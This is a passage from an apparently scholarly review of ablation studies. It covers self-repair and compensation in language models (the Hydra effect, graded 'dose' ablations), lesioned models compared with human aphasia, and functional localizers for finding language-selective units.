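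While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the premotor cortex on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence this area briefly. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the activity there soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Mice whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected could still maintain the activity in each hemisphere separately. Each side can therefore hold the plan alone, and the connection between them lets one side restore the other.

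A researcher who silenced only one side and looked only at the end of the waiting period would find little wrong, as would one who pruned only one of two attention heads that do the same job. Bell and Bultitude describe a similar case in eye movements. Destroying either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, causes only temporary deficits, but destroying both causes lasting ones.

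Compensation can begin while a brain area is still silenced. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a parietal area on one side of the brain, which biased perceptual decisions. The bias faded quickly although the silencing continued, and it was smaller in later sessions. They suggest that such compensation may explain why some inactivation studies find weak effects or none.

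### Compensation without learning

Hu and colleagues compare the finch result with compensation in language models. Both are good reasons not to infer a part's function directly from the effect of removing it, but the mechanisms differ. HVC itself seems to have changed after the lesion. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so its later parts apply the same calculations to a different input. Any compensation happens within the same run and disappears when the researcher restores the part. The model cannot relearn, so whatever compensates must already have been able to do so before the lesion. The mouse result is closer to the language model case, because the other hemisphere already held the plan.

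The first well-known case of a language model compensating for a lesion came from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads complete the sentence by copying "Mary". When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this, since it switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

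*The Hydra Effect* tested whether dropout explains this compensation, using a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights, trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention layer at a time by resampling. Later layers still compensated, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

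The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, excluding its influence on later layers. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers that use the missing output.

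To find out what made up the difference, they compared the direct effect of every later part in the two runs and added up the changes:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l}\left[DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\right]$$

Here $l$ runs over all the attention layers and feed-forward blocks after the ablated layer, and $DE_l$ is the direct effect of part $l$. Suppose the ablated layer had added 2.0 to the score of "baseball". After the ablation, a later attention layer adds 1.3 to the score instead of 0.5, and a later feed-forward block lowers it by 0.4 instead of 1.0. The compensation is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. These numbers are invented, but compensation did restore about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where it was strongest.

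The two parts in this example compensate in different ways. The attention layer contributes more, which is the "Hydra effect". The feed-forward block stops counteracting a contribution that is no longer there. *The Hydra Effect* calls such counteraction erasure, and illustrates the difference with a tiny model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. If $f = -x$, the output is always 0, and ablating $x$ changes nothing because $f$ was already cancelling it. If instead $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, the output is always $u$, and ablating $x$ also changes nothing. An ablation without effect therefore does not show whether the part was always cancelled or has a backup.

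In Chinchilla, both attention layers and feed-forward blocks compensated for ablations. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, and feed-forward blocks for nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32. At that layer, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later parts changed. It is unclear why training should produce this, since the model is never damaged this way in use. One conjecture is that training sometimes breaks a part temporarily, which would favour networks that can compensate.

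Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers and factual statements to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the score of the correct next word minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the score falls by more than 0.5, the self-repair is negative, which means later parts have broken down rather than compensated.

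Self-repair appeared in several families of models, mostly in later layers, and was usually incomplete. It varied greatly from word to word for the same head, and ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct word's score. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms.

One does not involve any later head or block. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the running sum by a number proportional to the sum's length (LayerNorm). Removing a head usually shortens the sum, so the model divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then, with no other change,

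$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a correct word has a score of 15, of which a head contributed 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Self-repair is therefore 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, almost the same as in the previous example, though no other part of the network has taken over the head's job. In one head that Rushing and Nanda studied closely, the divisor shrank for about 91% of words under resample ablation and for all of them under zero ablation. Averaged over many heads, the rescaling made up for around 30% of the direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough indication.

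The other mechanism is that a few feed-forward units stop erasing part of the head's output once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later unit that reacts to the head subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the unit's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, as if 0.7 had been repaired. A handful of units often accounted for most of a block's self-repair, but they differed from text to text. For one head, no unit was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the words examined.

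Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They offered a speculative explanation for part of it, in which the running sum serves as a draft answer that each layer improves. Once an early head has done a job, later heads capable of the same job would have nothing left to do, but if the early head were removed, one of them would do the job instead. They supported this idea by finding heads that contributed less when their own output was added to their input in advance. However, some basic types of head did not seem to be repaired at all.

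Incomplete self-repair is less of a problem for researchers who want only a list of the important parts, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out. Borderline parts are more likely to be missed.

### Ablation as a dose

An ablation normally gives one measurement with the part intact and one with it removed, which doesn't show how the response develops in between. A later part might respond only once the signal has almost gone, or in proportion to the loss all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes the signal in steps.

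They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two feed-forward units, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. Let a core unit's activity be $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. If the researcher sets the unit to the value $v$, the dose is

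$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its normal activity, and a dose of −1 gives it the activity it has for the partner statement. Doses in between give intermediate values, and at 0, the midpoint, the unit's activity no longer distinguishes true from false.

Suppose a unit's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$. For the true statement, $\Delta = -4$, and setting the unit to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. For the false statement, $\Delta = +4$, and the dose is +2. Both doses are outside the natural range, in opposite directions.

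| Dose | Activity on the true statement | Activity on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 8 | 0 |
| +1 (intact) | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 (swapped) | 2 | 6 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 |

Zeroing this unit produces an exaggerated "false" signal on both statements. This reverses the unit's normal signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. A researcher who treats both cases as "the unit removed" would be averaging the effects of two different interventions.

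Mean ablation avoids this on average, but not for every pair. If the average over all statements is 4.5, the true statement in the example gets a dose of +0.25. For a pair with activities of 4.2 and 3.8, the same replacement gives the true statement a dose of +2.5, because the contrast in the denominator is small. With resampling, the dose depends on which other input supplies the value.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how a later unit or pattern affects the verdict at each dose. They replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. A positive result $E$ means that the part supports the right verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. They propose that

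$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it depends on the core. Parts with a negative $\gamma$ are "counterweights", which oppose the core, and parts with a positive $\gamma$ are "relays", which pass its signal on.

With invented values of own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5, a counterweight contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2.0 at a dose of −1. A researcher who only swapped the core's activity would see a part that had opposed the right verdict start to support it. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the part always opposes whatever the core signals, so it supports the right verdict once the core signals the wrong one.

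The researchers used only the weights to choose which parts to test, picking units and patterns whose output raises or lowers the scores of words for truth or falsity. Of the 81 parts that the core could reach, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 before measuring the responses at +½ and −½. The predictions typically missed by 9% of a part's response range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the researchers limit their claim to the natural range.

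They also found that the law held in seven of the ten heads they could test in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 Small circuit, and all seven were counterweights. In the four larger models, parts whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have a larger $\gamma$ (rank correlation 0.73 overall). The weights can therefore be used to roughly predict which parts will respond most strongly, but not whether they will oppose or support the core.

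### One cause or several

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation: the lesion releases an opposition that was already present. Part of this was already known. Rushing and Nanda's erasing units work this way, and so does a head in GPT-2 Small that Callum McDougall and colleagues found to suppress the word the model is about to predict. Ahmad and colleagues add a controlled dose and evidence that many parts respond in proportion to it. Differences in dose could also plausibly explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since the same ablation can be a small dose on one sentence and a large one in the opposite direction on the next.

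The straight line is weaker evidence against parts that switch on than it appears. A unit could be silent when the core's activity is above 4 and otherwise have an activity of 4 minus the core's. On the true statement in the table, this unit is silent in the intact model and becomes active only after the core is swapped, as a backup would. But the measure is the unit's activity on the true statement minus its activity on the partner, which is 0 − 2 = −2 at a dose of +1, −1 at +½, 0 at 0, +1 at −½ and +2 at −1. These values lie on a straight line. A unit that switches on when the core's activity falls below 3 would give a bent line, so the test can rule out some backups, but not those that switch on near the midpoint.

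Other smooth responses would also be consistent with the line, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 81 chosen parts, 68 respond to the core, but this count doesn't measure how much of the total compensation they account for. Because the researchers chose parts connected with words for truth and falsity, the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere in the model.

The findings on rescaling conflict most clearly with the earlier work. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with roughly 30% for Rushing and Nanda. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced one natural value of one or two units with another, and there is little reason to expect this to shorten the running sum. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads, often ones that agreed with the rest of the sum, which does shorten it. Rescaling magnifies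 everything that remains rather than counteracting any particular part, so it counts as a second cause of self-repair, at least when researchers ablate whole heads.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, where the answer is a single word, and they leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer passages. Their account seems right for many of the parts they tested, and it is a good reason to vary the strength of an ablation instead of relying on a single replacement value. Testing whether it covers most self-repair in ordinary text would require running the same graded experiment on the heads and texts that Rushing and Nanda used.

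## Language models damaged to imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Its types include Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting; Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense; anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words; and conduction aphasia, in which the main difficulty is repeating what someone else has said. Several groups have recently damaged language models and compared the models' errors with those of patients. They hope that a model that makes similar errors could help explain how language is organised, or let therapists test a treatment before using it on people.

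Clinicians diagnose aphasia with standard tests. The Western Aphasia Battery covers spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, and combines the results into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. In the Philadelphia Naming Test, patients name 175 pictures, and clinicians classify each error by type. If the picture shows a cat, "dog" is a semantic error, "mat" is a formal error because it only sounds similar, and "rat" is a mixed error. Patients may also say an unrelated word, invent one (a neologism) or say nothing.

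Most language models can't see, hear or speak, so Roll, Kries and colleagues use the Text Aphasia Battery in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). The battery looks for 21 symptoms in written output, such as missing function words. They also warn against relying on the classic types of aphasia, because patients with the same diagnosis can differ a great deal.

### Crossed deficits without modules

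Researchers damaged neural networks to study patients long before there were large language models. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned small networks that linked written words to meanings, and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia. People with this reading disorder may see "peach" and say "apricot". Given a word, the networks settled over several steps into a stable pattern that represented its meaning. Damage could make them settle into the pattern for a word with a similar meaning instead.

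In 1993 David Plaut and Shallice produced opposite deficits in such networks by damaging different connections. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning affected abstract words more, while severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough pattern into an exact meaning, affected concrete words more. The network had no separate part for either kind of word, but concrete words had richer meanings and so relied more on the clean-up connections.

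An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the network reads a word correctly if the word's meaning gets at least 3 units of support. Abstract words get 3 units from the direct connections and 1 from the clean-up, and concrete words get 2 and 4.

| Damage | Support for abstract words | Support for concrete words | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | Both kinds |
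| All direct connections | 1 | 4 | Concrete only |
| Half the clean-up | 3.5 | 4 | Both kinds |
| All the clean-up | 3 | 2 | Abstract only |

The two complete lesions form a double dissociation, although both sets of connections help with both kinds of word. A difference in degree and a threshold were enough to produce it. Measuring support instead of correct answers would show that each lesion harmed both kinds of word, but unequally. This is another reason to prefer a graded measure, such as the margin, to accuracy.

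A double dissociation shows that the two lesions remove different things and that the two tasks depend on those things to different degrees, but it doesn't show that either damaged part serves only one task.

Neuropsychologists have disagreed for decades about what a double dissociation shows. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, write that it supports the "relative functional independence" of two brain areas, but note that many researchers still treat it as evidence of modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as hard-wired and largely closed off from the rest of the mind. Shallice thought this too rigid for neuropsychology and preferred to speak of subsystems that work on partly different principles.

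The neurologist Kurt Goldstein was an early critic of modularity. He observed that brain lesions rarely destroy one ability and leave the others intact, and that patients often regain some of what they lost. Damage to one part can disrupt a function that a whole network carries out, so losing the function doesn't locate it in the damaged part. Ramminger and colleagues add that a defender of modules can always reply that a particular lesion was not pure enough, which makes the dispute hard to settle by studying patients.

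Artificial networks allow a stricter test. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) calls a network modular if ablating one subspace impairs one computation and preserves another, while ablating a second subspace does the reverse. The modules can be separate groups of units or separate sets of directions in the network's activity, which need not be at right angles to each other, so inspecting single units may miss some modules. How much the test proves depends on what counts as preserving a computation. In the table, a researcher who counted only correct answers would find two modules.

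### Lesions that resemble syndromes

The first model here is OLMoE. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Bridging Brains and Models* because, like Mixtral, it divides its feed-forward work among experts. It has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight experts per layer for each token. The researchers damaged an expert by overwriting its weights with random numbers of ordinary size. They used random numbers rather than zeros because injured brain tissue often stays active but no longer performs its function.

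The researchers tested the damaged models on meaning and grammar. The meaning score was the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. The grammar score was the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They damaged every expert in turn, ranked the harmful lesions for each test, and then damaged the top tenth of each list together. The meaning score fell from 0.569 to 0.107 and the grammar score from 75.4% to 57.4%.

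When the researchers asked for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, the model with the grammar lesion wrote "classic" five times in a row, which they compared to Broca's aphasia. A model with a larger meaning lesion wrote about "the process of a process", which they compared to Wernicke's aphasia.

The lesions were less specific than these comparisons suggest. Damaging any one of 551 of the model's 1,024 experts lowered the meaning score, and damaging any one of 1,020 lowered the grammar score, so nearly all of them count as grammar experts. Four experts were among the 15 most important for both tests, and the researchers left these out of the group lesions to get purer syndromes. They also reported each group lesion's effect only on the test used to choose it, but showing a double dissociation requires results from both tests.

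Then the researchers froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday dialogue, as a model of therapy. The grammar score rose from 57.4% to 65.4%. The meaning score, which was 0.089 after a fifth of the list was lesioned, rose to 0.210. Retraining on material from the tests themselves brought the scores to 98.9% and 0.619, both higher than in the intact model. The model had probably learned the tests rather than recovered a lost ability.

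In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, the same group (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked the experts, or in OLMo the feed-forward units, by how much they contributed to this training. Then they damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of each ranking in the original models and tested the damaged models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text.

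The targeted lesions lowered the Aphasia Quotient more than random lesions of the same size, and larger lesions lowered it further. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing about equal harm. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the gap widened as the lesions grew. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models separate language functions more clearly.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the Aphasia Quotient measures severity. Two curves that fall at different speeds show that one lesion is worse, but the types of aphasia differ in which abilities fail, and a total score can't show that. The cutoff is also less informative than it looks, because the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and losing about one point was enough to put them in the clinical range. The examples of the damaged models' answers are suggestive, but there are only a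 few.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried to match individual patients. They used LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image network with a 13-billion-weight language model, and data from 278 patients who had taken the Philadelphia Naming Test. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, and the researchers used only those. They damaged one of the 40 language layers at a time by multiplying the weights of randomly chosen units by random factors:

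$$w' = w(1 + \epsilon), \quad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0, and even at 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights change sign. The researchers combined 40 layers, ten noise levels and ten proportions of damaged units into 4,000 kinds of lesion, and repeated each with 50 random seeds.

Noise in the earliest layers mostly left the model unable to answer, noise in the middle and upper layers produced semantic errors, and heavy noise in the last layers produced invented words. Formal errors made up only about 8.4% of answers even at the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% in patients who made mainly this kind of error.

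For each patient, Yang and colleagues then searched for the lesion that brought the model's numbers of correct answers and errors closest to the patient's. They counted a response category as matched if the difference was within the variation seen when people take the test twice. The best lesion matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients and all seven for 79.5%.

The share of patients matched depends heavily on the size of the search. When the researchers drew five lesions at random per patient, about 35% of patients had a match in at least six categories. Searching all 4,000 kinds of lesion with one seed gave about 91%, and searching all 200,000 runs gave 97.8%. To check whether the model's combinations of errors were realistic, the researchers shuffled the counts of each category independently and drew five of these artificial profiles, which matched about 26% of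 patients. The five random lesions did better than the artificial profiles, which is some evidence of realistic structure, but the advantage is much smaller than one would expect from the 97.8% figure.

The matches also provide little evidence about which units matter, because restricting the noise to the units that responded most during naming changed the rate of good matches by only about one percentage point.

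*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) uses a damaged model's errors to predict where a person who made the same errors would have brain damage. For models that made mainly semantic errors, the predicted damage was in the ventral stream, the brain's pathway from sound to meaning. But the researchers had learned the link between errors and brain damage from patients, in whom semantic errors already tend to accompany ventral damage. They acknowledge that the anatomical pattern may therefore come from the patients rather than from the language model.

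### Symptoms across all lesions

Roll and colleagues recorded what each lesion did instead of looking for lesions whose effects resembled a syndrome. They used five models of about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its weights to zero. They tested seven kinds of matrix: the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer, and the matrices that expand ("up"), scale ("gate") and compress ("down") the numbers in a feed-forward block.

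Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored outputs. The main analyses used the 44,527 that remained after the researchers removed repeats.

Attention lesions and feed-forward lesions were about equally harmful. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and in 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward lesions tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and to what the battery classes as phonology. This difference appeared in all three model families and remained when the researchers replaced the weights with their average instead of zero. But it was small, with an overall distance between the two symptom profiles of 3.7 percentage points,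 or about 8 when the lesion removed a whole matrix.

Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after early lesions, while problems with phonology and fluency were most common after lesions about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers may determine what to say and later layers how to write it.

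Single-layer lesions produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights. Damaging several layers at once restored the difference between attention and feed-forward blocks. Removing a quarter of the gate weights produced repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the key weights. Larger models may have more spare capacity, or their later layers may compensate more, but this test could not distinguish between these explanations.

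Yang and colleagues could disrupt an even larger model by damaging one layer, probably because they used a different kind of damage. Zeroing one matrix removes a contribution from the running sum, whereas their heavy noise in all of a layer's matrices adds a misleading contribution that every later layer receives.

Roll and colleagues then applied the same scoring to 6,000 transcribed samples of human speech from the AphasiaBank database. They used 1,000 samples from healthy speakers and 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia.

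| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of this mismatch comes from the study's design. The model outputs include runs of intact models and many lesions that had no effect, whereas most of the human speakers had a diagnosis. The models also always chose the most probable next word, which makes them more likely to repeat themselves in loops. But these choices would hardly explain why the models almost never showed difficulty finding words, the most typical symptom in patients.

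The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of samples that human experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three pairs did in models. Fifty of the 306 human samples fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia syndromes depend on how the brain happens to be organised and would not appear in every damaged language system. Their results are good evidence for the second claim, at least for text models of this size. They are weaker evidence that brain organisation explains the syndromes, because the models also differ from people in what they learned, how they learned it and their lack of speech. When the researchers looked specifically for lesions whose effects resembled types of aphasia, they did find some.

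### What a lesion found by searching can show

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberate search of this kind. Damaged models often produce garble that no patient would, which was a weakness in earlier work, so the researchers first trained a classifier to sort text into five classes: healthy speech, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning failures such as stray brackets and endless loops. It correctly classified 83.3% of human transcripts held out from training.

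The search prompts a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The target class is aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. The search removes each attention head individually and ranks the heads by how strongly the classifier then assigns the answer to the target class. It then removes heads cumulatively in this order until the class gets a probability above 0.5, and puts back every head that isn't needed to stay above 0.5. With seven models, two prompts and three targets, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, while an earlier method that compared the text with patients' transcripts succeeded in two. Over all 11 models, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

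In one case, removing 101 attention heads from a Llama model with 13 billion weights reduced its retelling of Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me". The classifier gave this output a 0.89 probability of Broca's aphasia, though the model still answered that it knew the story.

The paper takes such results as evidence that distinct circuits govern functions such as grammatical fluency. However, a search that can try many lesions is likely to find one that produces the symptom, whether or not the lesion has anything to do with the function. Suppose each lesion had a 2% chance of producing a Broca-like answer by luck. If a researcher tried 200 independent lesions, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. The lesions in this search were not independent, so this isn't an estimate of its error rate. Success isn't guaranteed either, since another search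 that tried up to 1,280 sets of heads succeeded in only 23 settings. Still, because a search can succeed by luck, success on the text used for the search is weak evidence about where a function lies.

A better test is to keep the lesion and change the task. When the researchers did this, the lesions still harmed the models' language. The lesioned models answered a median of 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. But of 184 scored answers to other prompts by models with a Broca or Wernicke lesion, only one showed the intended type of aphasia. If the removed heads handled grammar, their loss should have affected grammar in the sandwich recipe as well as in Cinderella.

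The lesions for the two types also overlapped and fell far short of a double dissociation. For the same model and story, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. If removing a head made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer look more like Wernicke's too, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Restoring heads gave a similar result. For a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83% of its heads made the aphasia-like answer disappear, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles and only 13% were healthy speech. The disappearance therefore may not mean that each of those heads was essential. The aphasia-like answer seems to have been a narrow state between kinds of failure, which the search had found by adjusting the damage.

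A lesion found by searching for a symptom shows that the network can produce the symptom without the lesioned parts. To locate a function, researchers would also need to show that the symptom appears on new tasks, that matched random lesions don't produce it, and that a different lesion impairs a different ability. Ideally, they would also find corresponding parts in sibling networks. The search in this study gives a useful map of heads whose joint loss harms language, but it doesn't locate grammar or meaning in the network.

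Steering carried over to other prompts much better. The researchers had each model read transcripts of patients and healthy speakers as if they were its own answers. For each type of aphasia, they took the difference between the model's average activity on the patients' transcripts and on the healthy speakers' as a direction. They chose the layer and strength using one story, then added the direction while the model answered other prompts. Human experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. They recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of 76 steered towards Broca's.

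This is good evidence that the models represent the difference between the two styles of speech in a way that can control their output. As with any steering, the intact model may not normally use these directions. The steered model may be imitating patients, much as a fluent speaker can imitate a stammer.

### Matching patients picture by picture

A model can make as many errors as a patient but on entirely different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore returned to LLaVA and tested whether the damaged model and patients made the same kind of error on the same pictures. They used data from 88 patients, many of whom had taken the naming test several times, and about 37 million naming attempts by the model.

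Yang and colleagues started from a theory that people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. Psychologists had supported the theory with small computer models that had vocabularies of 30 to 40 words. Because the two stages were built into these models, they could hardly test whether the stages exist. LLaVA was not built to model naming, and it has no stage for sounds, since it builds words from pieces of text that commonly occur together. Yang and colleagues predicted that its errors of meaning would occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors, but that its errors of sound would not.

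For each of eight kinds of answer, the researchers ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave it and again by how often the damaged model did, then correlated the two rankings. Six kinds, including correct answers, semantic errors and mixed errors, had correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations for formal errors (0.11) and neologisms (0.08) were not distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that rarity cannot explain the two low correlations, because semantic errors were less common than formal errors and still had a higher one.

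The pattern fits the prediction, and because the prediction could have failed, this design is stronger than searching for the best match. It is less clear that the pattern proves people have two stages. The correlation of 0.50 could arise partly because unfamiliar objects, such as a stethoscope, are hard for any system to name. The two near-zero correlations show only that the model lacks something that affects the patients' errors, and it lacks much besides a stage for sounds.

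The simple theory also fits one result poorly. It places nonwords that sound like the target in the second stage, yet their correlation was 0.35. Yang and colleagues had left the prediction for nonwords open, and afterwards suggested that difficulties with meaning determine which pictures produce them. As a more direct test, they propose adding a component for speech sounds to the model and seeing whether the formal errors begin to match.

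The comparison also qualifies the earlier study's 97.8% figure. Apart from failures to answer, the patients' most common kind of error never matched the model's. Patients often produced a nonword or a similar-sounding word, while the model tended to break down completely. Severely affected patients were the hardest to match because they made more errors involving sound.

### What divides the two sides

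Researchers on both sides agree that damaging a language model causes systematic failures that depend on where the damage is. They also agree that some of these failures resemble symptoms of aphasia, but that the resemblance is incomplete. Yang and colleagues, who make the strongest claims about individual patients, found too few formal errors from the start. Neither Roll and colleagues nor the researchers behind the Cinderella search claim that attention heads or feed-forward blocks correspond to Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

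Yang and colleagues think a partial match with patients' symptoms already makes damaged models promising stand-ins for patients, and that such models might one day help clinicians choose a treatment. Roll and colleagues think the differences across the whole set of symptoms outweigh the matches. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A study that reports the lesion that best matches each patient will find more similarity than one that averages over all lesions, and counting seven kinds of naming error leaves out most of what goes wrong in conversation.

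The evidence so far favours Roll and colleagues on the question of organisation. Damaging separate parts of a model has not reproducibly produced the two classic syndromes, and the one study that tested its Broca and Wernicke lesions on new prompts found that the types did not persist. A model could be a useful stand-in for patients without being organised like a brain, but it would have to predict something about a patient that the researchers had not used to choose the lesion, such as the result of another language test or the response to therapy. In the picture-by-picture study, changes in accuracy among the 68 patients who had taken the test at least four times were not reliably related to changes in the noise level that best matched them.

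## Finding specialised units with localizer tasks

The search for an aphasia-like lesion selected attention heads by the same symptom the lesion was supposed to explain. Neuroscientists avoid this problem with a functional localizer, a short, separate test that identifies a brain region by its responses before the main experiment. Several groups have now used localizers to find units in language models and then removed those units.

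### From the scanner to the model

In the standard language localizer, volunteers in a scanner read sentences and strings of invented words such as "REDENTION ZOOD CRE", which lack the grammar and meaning of the sentences. The scanner records activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. As *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) describes, researchers subtract each voxel's response to invented words from its response to sentences, separately for each volunteer. Areas that only process the shapes of letters respond about equally to both, so the subtraction removes them. The remaining areas respond little to music or arithmetic, and people with damage confined to them can often still calculate and work out what someone else believes.

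AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same test on 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from the brain studies. They counted each coordinate of the running sum after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and a running sum of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. For every unit they compared the size of its activity on the two kinds of text, using Welch's $t$:

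$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

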